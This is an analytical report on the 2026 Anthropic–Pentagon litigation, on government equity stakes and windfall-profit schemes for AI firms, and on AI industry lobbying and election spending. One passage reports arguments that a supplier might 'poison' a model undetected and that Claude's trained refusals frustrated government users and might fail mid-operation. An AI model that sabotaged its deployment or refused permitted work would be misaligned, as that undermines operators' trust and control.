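Lin's order of 26 March was a preliminary injunction, which suspended the measures until she could decide the case. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about the military chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Fortune's *U.S. judge blocks Pentagon’s ‘Orwellian notion’* (2026). The injunction did not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic or prevent it from switching suppliers.

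The Washington judges, by contrast, were reluctant to manage how the military obtained AI while the United States was at war with Iran. They gave this concern more weight than the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. Together the two decisions kept Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts but let other agencies keep buying from it. Defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere, MeriTalk reported.

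In August Lin ruled without a trial because the main facts were undisputed. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which violates the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond before punishing it. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the 2010 law's definition of a supply-chain risk and that Hegseth had never properly considered milder measures. Lin rejected one argument, for which Anthropic had cited the Supreme Court's 1952 ruling on the steel mills. She held that the company had not shown that Trump lacked the power to order every agency to stop using its products.

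Lin's ruling did not cover the exclusion under the 2018 act, so Michael wasn't defying it when he posted a week later that the designation stood. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that exclusion. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its view that Claude was a security risk, and that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

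In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant it, because that court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and full appeals courts rarely grant rehearings. Going into December 2026, Anthropic was still shut out of Pentagon work, while Lin's ruling protected its other business.

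### Why the judges disagreed

The main disagreement was about motive, because a government may drop a supplier over a contract term but may not punish one for criticism. Lin found much of her evidence of punishment in the government's own words. Michael's memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown, and Hegseth's post accused the company of "arrogance". Anthropic's two limits had also been in force for two years while officials praised Claude, and nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. The D.C. Circuit's majority concluded instead that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a term the department considered essential.

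The timing fits both accounts, since Amodei's refusal and his public statement were the same event. The ultimatum two days earlier supports the government's account, because Hegseth tied the designation to the contract term and not to anything Anthropic might say. But newspapers had already been covering the dispute since January. The breadth of the measures is stronger evidence that the government wanted to punish Anthropic. A worry about military software does not explain why the federal housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude. The D.C. Circuit did not have to explain this, because it was reviewing only the narrower exclusion. The Pentagon may have had a lawful reason to exclude Claude from its own systems, and the wider campaign may still have been retaliation. But the two rulings conflict, because Lin also struck down the narrower designation under the 2010 law.

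The judges also differed over what Anthropic could do to the military. Michael warned in his memo that the company might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that each new version must pass the Pentagon's tests. The government then dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version in ways that testers would miss. Lin answered that the same is true of any AI supplier. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who joined Katsas in the majority, treated the difficulty of seeing inside a model as a reason to defer to the Pentagon and called Claude "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

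The majority had a stronger point that doesn't depend on sabotage. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so it can refuse without anyone at the company intervening, and these refusals had frustrated government users more than once. The majority therefore took seriously Hegseth's warning that constrained models might fail in the middle of an operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Lin discussed one case of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Testing should catch refusals in the situations that testers foresee, but it can't cover every situation in a war.

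That worry about reliability is reasonable, but it has little to do with the hidden malicious code that concerned Congress in 2010. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, makes a similar objection about the 2018 act, arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling while Congress's own words point to other threats. CCIA, the technology companies' trade association, makes a more practical argument that the ruling widens the range of conduct that counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain where they stand (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

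### Who should set the limits

Katsas stated the government's principle that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. Voters can remove a president who misuses the military, but they cannot remove Amodei. Commanders need to know before an operation what their tools will do, and they can't stop to ask a company for permission. If every supplier set its own limits, a military with ten suppliers would operate under ten sets of rules written by people nobody elected. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backs the administration, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier that takes on critical work and then keeps control over lawful uses.

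Anthropic holds that a company may decide what it sells, especially when it knows better than the customer where its product fails. Its refusal does not stop the government from doing anything lawful with another product. A promise to obey the law is also a weak protection when officials interpret that law themselves. And if the state punishes companies for explaining their refusals, the public loses warnings from the people who understand the technology best. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies made this last argument to Lin, and staff from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in Washington. At a hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and he would not answer yes or no.

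These principles are compatible as long as both sides can refuse the deal. The Pentagon can buy elsewhere, and Anthropic can keep its limits and lose the sale. Amodei accepted that outcome when he offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. The principles conflict when the Pentagon has no alternative, because Anthropic's refusal then works as a veto. In February the Pentagon had no substitute for Claude on its classified systems, so Hegseth's complaint about a veto had some merit, though much less by May, when other suppliers had signed up. Dropping Anthropic as a supplier would have respected both principles, but using the Defense Production Act to force a sale would have violated Anthropic's outright.

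### What the refusal cost and what it changed

Anthropic's refusal did not keep AI out of the uses the company objected to. Anthropic could withhold only its own models, and OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon gave the department the prospect of a capable replacement the same day. By June the department had moved most of its AI work off Claude. The 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products passed around 1 September, more than three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled, so even a ruling in Anthropic's favor would have come too late to keep Claude in place. Lin could stop the government from punishing Anthropic, but her orders did not require the Pentagon to keep buying from it.

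The financial cost to Anthropic is harder to judge. The company told Lin that the full set of measures would eliminate between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total revenue for 2026 by billions of dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the dispute. Its revenue then grew rapidly, but as Lin pointed out, growth after she suspended the measures shows little about what they would have done. Anthropic could also afford to lose the contract, since the full $200 million over two years was less than 1% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A smaller lab that depended on the military for most of its income would have found it much harder to refuse.

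The dispute also does not show how many companies have given in, because a company that quietly accepts the Pentagon's terms for fear of similar treatment does not file a lawsuit. The Pentagon never faced a joint refusal either. If OpenAI and Google had insisted on the same two limits in February, Hegseth might have accepted them, or he might have carried out his threat to compel a lab to supply him.

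## How governments claim a share of AI profits

In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, President Trump and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, all liked the idea of the public owning shares in AI companies, although Sanders wanted ten times as much as Altman offered. That debate was separate from the June 2026 export order and the Pentagon's blacklist, neither of which brought the US government any of Anthropic's money.

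### How much there is to claim

Most of an innovation's value goes to its users, because competitors copy it and prices fall. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) reports the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that American innovators since the Second World War had kept only about 2.2% of the value their innovations created. His figure counts only profits above the normal return on investment and risk.

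Nordhaus based his 2.2% figure on estimates that innovators kept about 7% of an innovation's value in the first year and that their extra profits then shrank by 20% a year. Suppose an invention is worth $100 a year to society indefinitely. The innovator gets $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than $1 by the tenth, while society still gets $100 every year. If we discount future years at 9%, the innovator's total is about 2.2% of society's.

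AI firms might keep more than this. Few companies can afford the compute to compete with them, and switching is costly for customers who have built their systems around one model. A lab that releases a better model every few months also keeps restarting Nordhaus's schedule, in which the innovator's share is largest in the first year. But AI firms might keep less if rivals catch up just as quickly. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that the best models are close to interchangeable, lose their value within months, and compete with free ones that are only slightly worse. Nordhaus also saw signs that computing and software firms kept less than the average innovator, because information is expensive to produce and cheap to copy.

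Investors have previously overestimated how much companies would profit from new technology. Technology companies gained roughly $6 trillion in market value between 1995 and 2000, which would have made sense if they could keep about 90% of the gains from faster innovation. By Nordhaus's estimates, they could expect to capture only about $400 billion.

If AI added $10 trillion a year to the world economy, the labs would get $220 billion even if they kept only 2.2% of it. But the other 97.8% would go to customers, workers and other businesses, so a government that taxed only the labs would miss most of the gains.

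### Taxes, export charges and advance promises

| Instrument | Who pays | When | What control the government gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit tax | Mainly shareholders | Once the firm has taxable profits | None |
| Consumption tax | Mainly customers | From the first sale | None |
| Equity stake | Existing shareholders, or taxpayers if the state buys the shares | At the transfer | Votes, if the shares carry them |
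| Charge on chip exports | The chipmaker and its foreign customers | At each licensed sale | It can refuse the licence |
| Windfall clause | Shareholders | Only if profits become extreme | None |

The United States already taxes corporate profits at a federal rate of 21%, but an AI lab can become enormous before it pays much of this tax, because companies can deduct past losses from later profits. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss over the first nine months of 2026.

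A consumption tax raises money from the start. A 5% tax on Anthropic's revenue over those nine months would have brought in about $1.7 billion. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that some people have proposed a tax on every token, the small unit of text by which labs usually measure and bill the use of a model. A flat tax per token would be highest, relative to price, for the cheapest models, and a business could avoid it by running a free model on its own machines. Still, consumption taxes are the most practical choice for a country with no frontier lab, because it can tax what its residents buy more easily than it can tax the profits of a company in California.

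The US government can charge for exports because it has the power to block them. Nvidia needs a licence to sell some of its chips abroad, and the government takes a cut of some of those sales. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) describes an interview in which Trump cited this cut as a success. If foreign buyers have no good alternative, Nvidia can pass much of the charge on to them.

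The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so whether the charge is legal depends on whether a payment agreed in return for a licence counts as a tax. Nvidia has little reason to challenge the charge in court, because it might lose the licence even if it won. The charge also gives the government a reason to approve sales it might otherwise block. At a hypothetical rate of 20%, refusing a $10 billion order on security grounds would cost the Treasury $2 billion.

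*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes a voluntary alternative, in which AI firms sign a binding promise to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. The amount depends on a firm's profits relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A firm would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

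In the paper's example, a firm makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, which is 0.1% of world product. It owes 1% of the next $2.4 trillion, or $24 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.3 trillion, or $464 billion, for a total of $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profits. World product today is above $100 trillion, so a firm would owe nothing until its annual profits passed $100 billion, and no specialist AI lab is close to that.

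The promise is cheap only if a firm makes it early. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed that a firm in 2019 had a 1% chance of huge profits, and calculated that making the promise would cost it about $650 million in expected present value. That was about 60% more than the most generous American company gave away in cash in 2015. They think American law allows the promise because courts judge a corporate gift by what directors could expect when they made it. By 2026 investors were valuing Anthropic at well over a trillion dollars and clearly saw more than a 1% chance of huge profits. At 10%, the same promise would cost ten times as much, and shareholders would be more likely to fight it.

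O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxing windfall profits might be better overall than a windfall clause. But a clause needs only a firm's signature, not a political majority, and it can send money abroad, whereas taxes on American labs go to the US Treasury. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that firms would use accounting tricks to avoid paying. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, built a mathematical model of an AI race and found that firms benefit from joining a windfall clause under a wide range of conditions, and rarely want to leave once they learn how capable their rivals are. This is encouraging, but a model can't show that a real firm would pay $488 billion without resisting. The clause has a commitment problem, though a milder one than most, because a court can enforce a promise to pay money.

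### The American debate over public shares

Intel set the precedent for taking shares. In August 2025 Trump announced that the company had agreed to give the government a 10% stake, worth roughly $10 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The government actually paid $8.9 billion for 9.9%, and by May 2026 the stake was worth more than $50 billion (Quartz, 2026). Trump recalled asking for the shares "for free" and regretted not asking for more. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) reports that by July the administration had made 30 such deals, worth $27 billion in total.

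The Intel stake is an imperfect guide to how stakes in AI labs would work. The government acquired its Intel shares under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises chipmaking, and no such law covers the labs. The shares also rose during a general boom in chip stocks, so the government's profit doesn't show that officials are good at picking companies.

Altman first suggested a government stake in OpenAI to Trump in early 2025. In April 2026 the company published a plan for a "public wealth fund" that would hold shares in AI companies and pay the returns to citizens. Sanders made the idea a central political issue at the start of June, when he called for the public to own half of the largest AI companies. On 5 June Trump told reporters that he had spoken to all the companies about a scheme in which the public "essentially becomes a partner". He said of Sanders that on economics "we have certain things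 that aren't that far apart" (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*).

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had attacked the idea that morning. He blamed AI executives for frightening the public with predictions of mass unemployment and joked that he could almost support Sanders's plan "as a stupidity tax". His serious objection was that government ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. He said a government that owned the AI systems people rely on could use them to watch citizens, rewrite history and reward approved behaviour. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, adds that Sacks expected conservatives to be among the targets.

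Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June. His office's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* gives these main terms:

- Every company with at least $200 million a year in AI-related sales would hand over 50% of its equity, once. Newer companies would do so when they reached that size.
- Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them within 90 days.
- A commission of seven would manage the shares. The president would nominate the members from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party.
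- The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, in direct payments and in spending on things such as health care and housing.
- Companies could not escape by moving their headquarters abroad, and the fund could not bail them out.

The companies would pay with newly issued shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund, halving every existing shareholder's percentage stake. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), which is hostile to the bill, notes that the tax would also apply to shares issued later, so the public's stake would stay at half. Despite that headline, Sanders's figure is $1,000 a year.

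Sanders expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion, and 5% of that is $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 per American. A $7 trillion fund implies companies worth $14 trillion in total, many times the combined value of OpenAI and Anthropic, so most of the money would have to come from larger businesses such as Nvidia, which Reason lists among the companies covered. Unless the companies paid large dividends, the fund would have to find buyers for $350 billion of shares every year, more than four times what Anthropic raised in the largest flotation on record.

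*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, claims that if AI companies lost value, the companies, not the government, would bear the losses. This is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. The fund and everyone's payments from it would still shrink as the companies lost value.

About seven in ten Americans supported the 50% transfer in a June survey that Schena cites, but Roll Call (2026) considered the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

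On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares, worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion. OpenAI would donate the shares to a fund, and it wanted the other American labs to give the same proportion. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) notes that nobody had settled who would run the fund or whether the shares would carry voting rights. The talks were at an early stage, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

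At the time, officials were deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favour. Altman defends the offer by arguing that the best way to share the benefits of AI is to give the public a financial interest in it. He had been making that case for more than a year, since well before any dispute over releases.

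Anthropic supports sharing the gains but has not offered the government any of its own stock. A source told Reuters in July that the company and the White House had never discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* ties its proposals to the level of unemployment. At about 5%, the company proposes letting publicly supported investment accounts, which can now hold only index funds, own shares in AI companies. At 10%, it proposes expanding unemployment insurance. It would turn to new taxes, basic income and sovereign wealth funds only if unemployment reached unprecedented levels. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in June taxing "relevant companies" or raising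 the tax on capital gains.

Sanders's summary cites Anthropic as having proposed a national wealth fund. This overstates Anthropic's position, because the document in question lists policy ideas that the company says it does not necessarily endorse. Anthropic's position commits it to much less than Sanders wants. Under its plan, the new taxes would never take effect if unemployment stayed low, even if AI profits soared.

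Trump returned to the subject in an interview published on 1 October. He ruled out nationalising the labs, but when the interviewers asked why the government didn't take shares in them as it had in Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that."

### What a 5% stake would pay

The yearly payment to each person from a public stake is

payment = stake × value of the firm × payout rate / population.

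Anthropic closed its first day of trading worth about $1.75 trillion. A 5% stake would be worth $87.5 billion. If the government sold that stake and divided the money once among roughly 343 million US residents, each would get about $255. If a fund kept the shares and paid out 4% of their value a year, each resident would get about $10 a year.

The payment would rise in proportion to profits as long as investors kept paying the same price for each dollar of profit. If profits doubled, the payment would be $20 a year. If profits grew 20% a year for ten years, they would multiply by about six and the payment would reach $63. A tenfold rise would bring it to about $100. But Anthropic's price already reflects investors' expectations of rapid growth, so they would probably pay less per dollar of profit once that growth had happened. If profits rose tenfold and investors paid half as much for each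 dollar of profit, the payment would be about $50.

Supporters of public shares often point to Alaska, whose Permanent Fund has saved part of the state's oil revenue since 1976 and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. By Schena's figures, the dividend was more than $3,200 in 2022 and is $1,200 in 2026. Alaska can pay this because it has few people. Its fund holds $91 billion for some 740,000 residents, or more than $120,000 each. A 5% stake in Anthropic is worth about as much as the whole fund, but divided among all Americans it would come to $255 each.

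A small stake also brings in less than an ordinary profit tax. If a lab makes $50 billion before tax, the 21% federal rate takes $10.5 billion. A shareholder with 5% then has a claim on 5% of the remaining $39.5 billion, or just under $2 billion. Raising the lab's tax rate from 21% to 25% would bring in about the same amount without the government owning any shares. But the government can sell shares before the lab makes a profit, and it keeps the proceeds even if the lab never makes one.

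### Whether a shareholder can regulate

The main objection to public stakes is that a government with shares in a company has a reason to protect it. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which gives officials an interest in that company's growth. The same officials decide whether the company's next model is safe to release. They might approve a risky model, or restrict the free models that compete with it. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the labs may want this protection as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own failure to make money.

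The strength of the temptation would depend on the size of the stake. If the public fund owned 5% of Anthropic, a safety order that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the fund about $9 billion, or $1 a year per resident at a 4% payout, which few voters would notice. Under Sanders's bill, a one-tenth fall in the whole industry's value would cost the fund $700 billion and every American about $100 a year, and voters would complain to politicians.

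A profit tax creates some of the same temptation, since the government already collects a fifth of the labs' profits. But the tax applies to every company, so the Treasury has little reason to prefer one lab to another. Owning shares in OpenAI alone would give it a reason to favor OpenAI. If all the leading labs contributed 5%, as OpenAI proposed, the government could be neutral among them, but it would still gain by protecting them from newcomers.

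Non-voting shares, the usual remedy, do not solve this problem. They would address Sacks's fear that the government would direct the labs from inside, but the government would still regulate the labs through laws and licences, and would still profit from lenient ones. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, the law professors whose proposal Sanders adopted, object that non-voting shares give the public money but no say. They also argue that a voluntary deal negotiated in private amounts to companies bribing Trump to hold back regulation.

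They prefer an independent fund, which they compare to the Federal Reserve. Independence helps if the fund's managers have no part in approving models and the people who approve models gain nothing when the shares rise. But it can't remove the pressure from voters who have come to expect a cheque. Anthropic's idea of putting AI shares in individual accounts has the same limit, although people who held a broad mix of companies would care less about any one lab.

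Sanders wants an active fund. His commissioners would vote for worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even against the interests of the other shareholders. Reason considers this self-defeating, because companies that put profit second would have less to pay out. Sanders could fairly answer that slowing AI down is one of his stated aims and is worth some lost income. The greater danger is that seven people would hold half the votes in every large American AI company. With exactly half, the commission could block a decision by itself and would need only one friendly shareholder to impose one. Congress's list, Senate confirmation, the party limit and the fixed terms would make it harder for a president to control the commission, but a majority of its members, four of the seven, could still come from the president's party.

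### Taking a company and paying for it

The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation", which usually means the market price. Sanders's bill avoids this cost by calling the transfer a tax. Bearer-Friend and Polcz rely on a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds. The case shows that a tax doesn't have to be paid in cash. It supports a tax that takes half of a company and seats on its board much less strongly, and the companies would certainly argue that this was a seizure. If they won, the government would owe them trillions of dollars.

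A government willing to pay for control of a company might not have to buy all of it. In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, Porcaro (2026) gives the example of a company with 100 million shares at $2 each. Taking all the shares costs the government $200 million, but taking 51% gives it control for $102 million. Anthropic separates control from ownership much further, because two special shares, one for its trust and one for the founders' company, control it without any claim on its profits. Porcaro argues that the government could take just those two shares and run Anthropic for far less than the $1.4 trillion at which the company then hoped to list.

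Porcaro admits that the price would not be zero, because control of Anthropic is worth something, and that courts might be sceptical. He expects the ordinary shareholders to have a weak claim, since they bought into a company that openly warned them it might put its mission above their returns. This seems too confident, because accepting that a trust with a public purpose might act against their interests is different from accepting that the government might. If a takeover cut Anthropic's value by 30%, shareholders would have lost about $525 billion and could afford to fight it in court. A president acting alone would also face the 1952 ruling on the steel mills. Even if the government got the shares cheaply, researchers could still leave.

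Porcaro does identify a drawback of the governance that Anthropic designed to protect its mission. The two shares that keep outside investors from taking over the company are also a small target for a government seeking control. Other technology companies are less exposed. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes, but a government would have to pay for the roughly 13% of the stock that carries them.

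Schneier and Sanders propose that the government wait for the price of OpenAI and Anthropic to fall. If investors abandon the companies, the government would take them over and divide them in two. Public research institutions, like the existing national laboratories, would develop the models. Local or regional utilities would run the data centres and charge regulated prices, as many do for water and electricity. Executives and investors would get no rescue payments, and researchers would earn civil-service salaries. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI labs.

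This plan largely solves the problem of compensation, because a failed company is cheap, but it leaves the problem of running costs. Anthropic alone has promised to spend $70 billion on compute within a year, more than a third of the roughly $200 billion that Congress spends annually on all research and development. Bankruptcy could cancel some of those contracts, but a public lab would need to sign new ones to stay at the frontier. The pay cut would also drive away many of the people who make the labs worth saving, unless the crash had left them without better options. Schneier and Sanders made their proposal in August 2026, when AI stocks were falling, but three months later investors paid $81 billion for a small part of Anthropic.

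## How governments and AI firms become allies, and what firms gain from it

AI firms usually win a government's support by trading favours with it, rather than by offering it shares, as OpenAI did. The American government can offer contracts, permits, electricity, chips and diplomatic help. In return, the firms can offer military and intelligence tools, investment at home, and a claim to world leadership in AI that a president can share.

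### What each side offers

Contracts are the most visible part of this trade, but they bring the firms little money. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, though it could spend much less. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites these awards as evidence that the government wants AI for military use. Even the full $800 million would be about 1% of what Anthropic alone has committed to spend on compute within a year.

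The government gets tools it could not easily build. The National Security Agency has reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, even while the Pentagon was trying to expel the company. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* that OpenAI agreed in 2024 to connect its systems to the defence company Anduril's data on drone threats.

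Firms probably gain more from permission and protection than from sales. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and to offer federal land for them. In a second order that day, he promised diplomatic and financial support for companies that export packages of American chips, data centres and models. The administration also argued the firms' case abroad. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", and the government pressed its allies to loosen their rules, as Abiri recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

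A lab can add to a country's standing without signing any contract. Patell and Guest report that when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the win as a sign of American state power. This perception helps a government that wants to look strong, but it is also dangerous, because a rival that sees no difference between a firm and its government may respond to a commercial breakthrough as if it were a military threat.

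### How cooperation turns into dependence

An agency that builds its work around one model finds it expensive to leave. Suppose it would have to spend $6 million to rebuild its software around a rival's equally good model, which it expects to use for three years. That comes to $2 million for each year of use, so the present supplier can charge up to $2 million a year more than the rival without losing the customer. In general,

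largest premium = cost of switching / years of use.

AI models go out of date quickly, which makes the premium larger. If the agency expects to switch again after one year, it can spread the $6 million over only that year. Instead of charging more, the supplier can use its advantage to insist on a restriction the agency dislikes.

The Pentagon depended on Claude in early 2026 but had moved most of its AI work to other models by June. A customer that large can therefore reverse its dependence on one lab, at least while several labs make comparable models. A small agency with few engineers would find switching harder. Adding suppliers also helps less if they all rent computing power from the same few cloud companies.

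Officials find it harder to stop depending on firms for knowledge. The government's own testing centre is tiny, and officials reportedly learned of the weakness in Fable's safeguards from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and competes with it. When the White House drafted its framework for testing models, it took comments from the labs it meant to test. Consulting them was sensible, since nobody else knows the models as well, but officials who can't judge the labs' answers end up letting the firms write part of the rules.

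After the export order, Anthropic promised that its staff would work alongside government testers. Those testers might learn enough to test without the company's help, or they might come to rely on it. The firms also depend on the government for export licences, permits and intelligence about foreign spies. Each side therefore has a reason to avoid a complete break, even during a bitter dispute.

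### Lobbying and hiring

Lobbying is the easiest channel of influence to measure, because federal law requires organisations to report what they spend on it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly as much as in earlier years. Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) found that Anthropic was spending more than the chipmaker Nvidia by the second quarter.

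The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports another jump in lobbying spending in the third quarter. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in those three months, the most of any big technology company. That was slightly more than OpenAI and Anthropic together had spent in six months.

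These are small sums by Washington's standards. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* puts all reported federal lobbying in 2025 at $5.33 billion. If total spending continued at that rate, the two labs accounted for about 0.2% of it in the first half of 2026. Anthropic earned roughly $4,600 in revenue for every dollar it spent on lobbying. But spending is a poor measure of access. In June, a phone call from Amazon's chief executive reportedly helped to set off the export order against Anthropic.

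Firms also gain access by hiring former officials. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI appointed as senior counsellor on national security Dan Driscoll, who had stepped down as secretary of the army two months earlier. As secretary, he had pushed the Pentagon to buy commercial software instead of commissioning its own, a policy that suits companies like OpenAI. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, told Rogelberg that OpenAI hires such people to strengthen its relationship with the government and its business with agencies.

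Such moves raise the concern that officials may favour a company they hope to join. No public evidence suggests that Driscoll did so. He left after reported clashes with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, so he may now have little influence at the Pentagon. Two appointments are too few to show how common the practice is. A better measure would be the share of senior officials handling AI who later join an AI firm, along with the decisions they made about that firm while in office.

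### What the election money bought

The AI industry spent far more on the 2026 midterm elections than on lobbying. Its political groups spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. A *super PAC* is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives a higher figure of more than $180 million, but it counts donations by AI companies, executives and investors, including those to nonprofits that need not name their donors. The groups also spent money on races for state offices, as Chenoweth (2026) describes in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*.

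Two opposed networks did most of the spending on Congress.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main backers | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, $25 million | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million |
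| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who lost | About $15 million for Bores |
| Florida's 25th District, general election | About $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz, who won | About $857,000 for Scott Singer, who lost |

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that it not spend the money on elections. The condition may restrict less than it seems, because the nonprofit can spend Anthropic's gift on its other work and save other donors' money for elections.

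Bores, a state legislator, co-wrote New York's RAISE Act on AI safety. He came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated an opponent without clearly gaining an ally. Public First lost the same race after spending nearly twice as much as Leading the Future.

The industry then largely avoided close contests. By late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, Sledge found. The most they spent on such a race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points.

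Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the night of the 2026 midterms, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) finds that anger over data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress. Even before the vote, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

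A high win rate would not have proved him wrong, because a super PAC can get one by backing favourites. The AI networks copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that claimed to have backed winners in about 92% of its races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that crypto and AI groups together had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result by the morning after the election. More than two-thirds of their combined spending was crypto money, so that count is only a rough guide to how the AI groups did.

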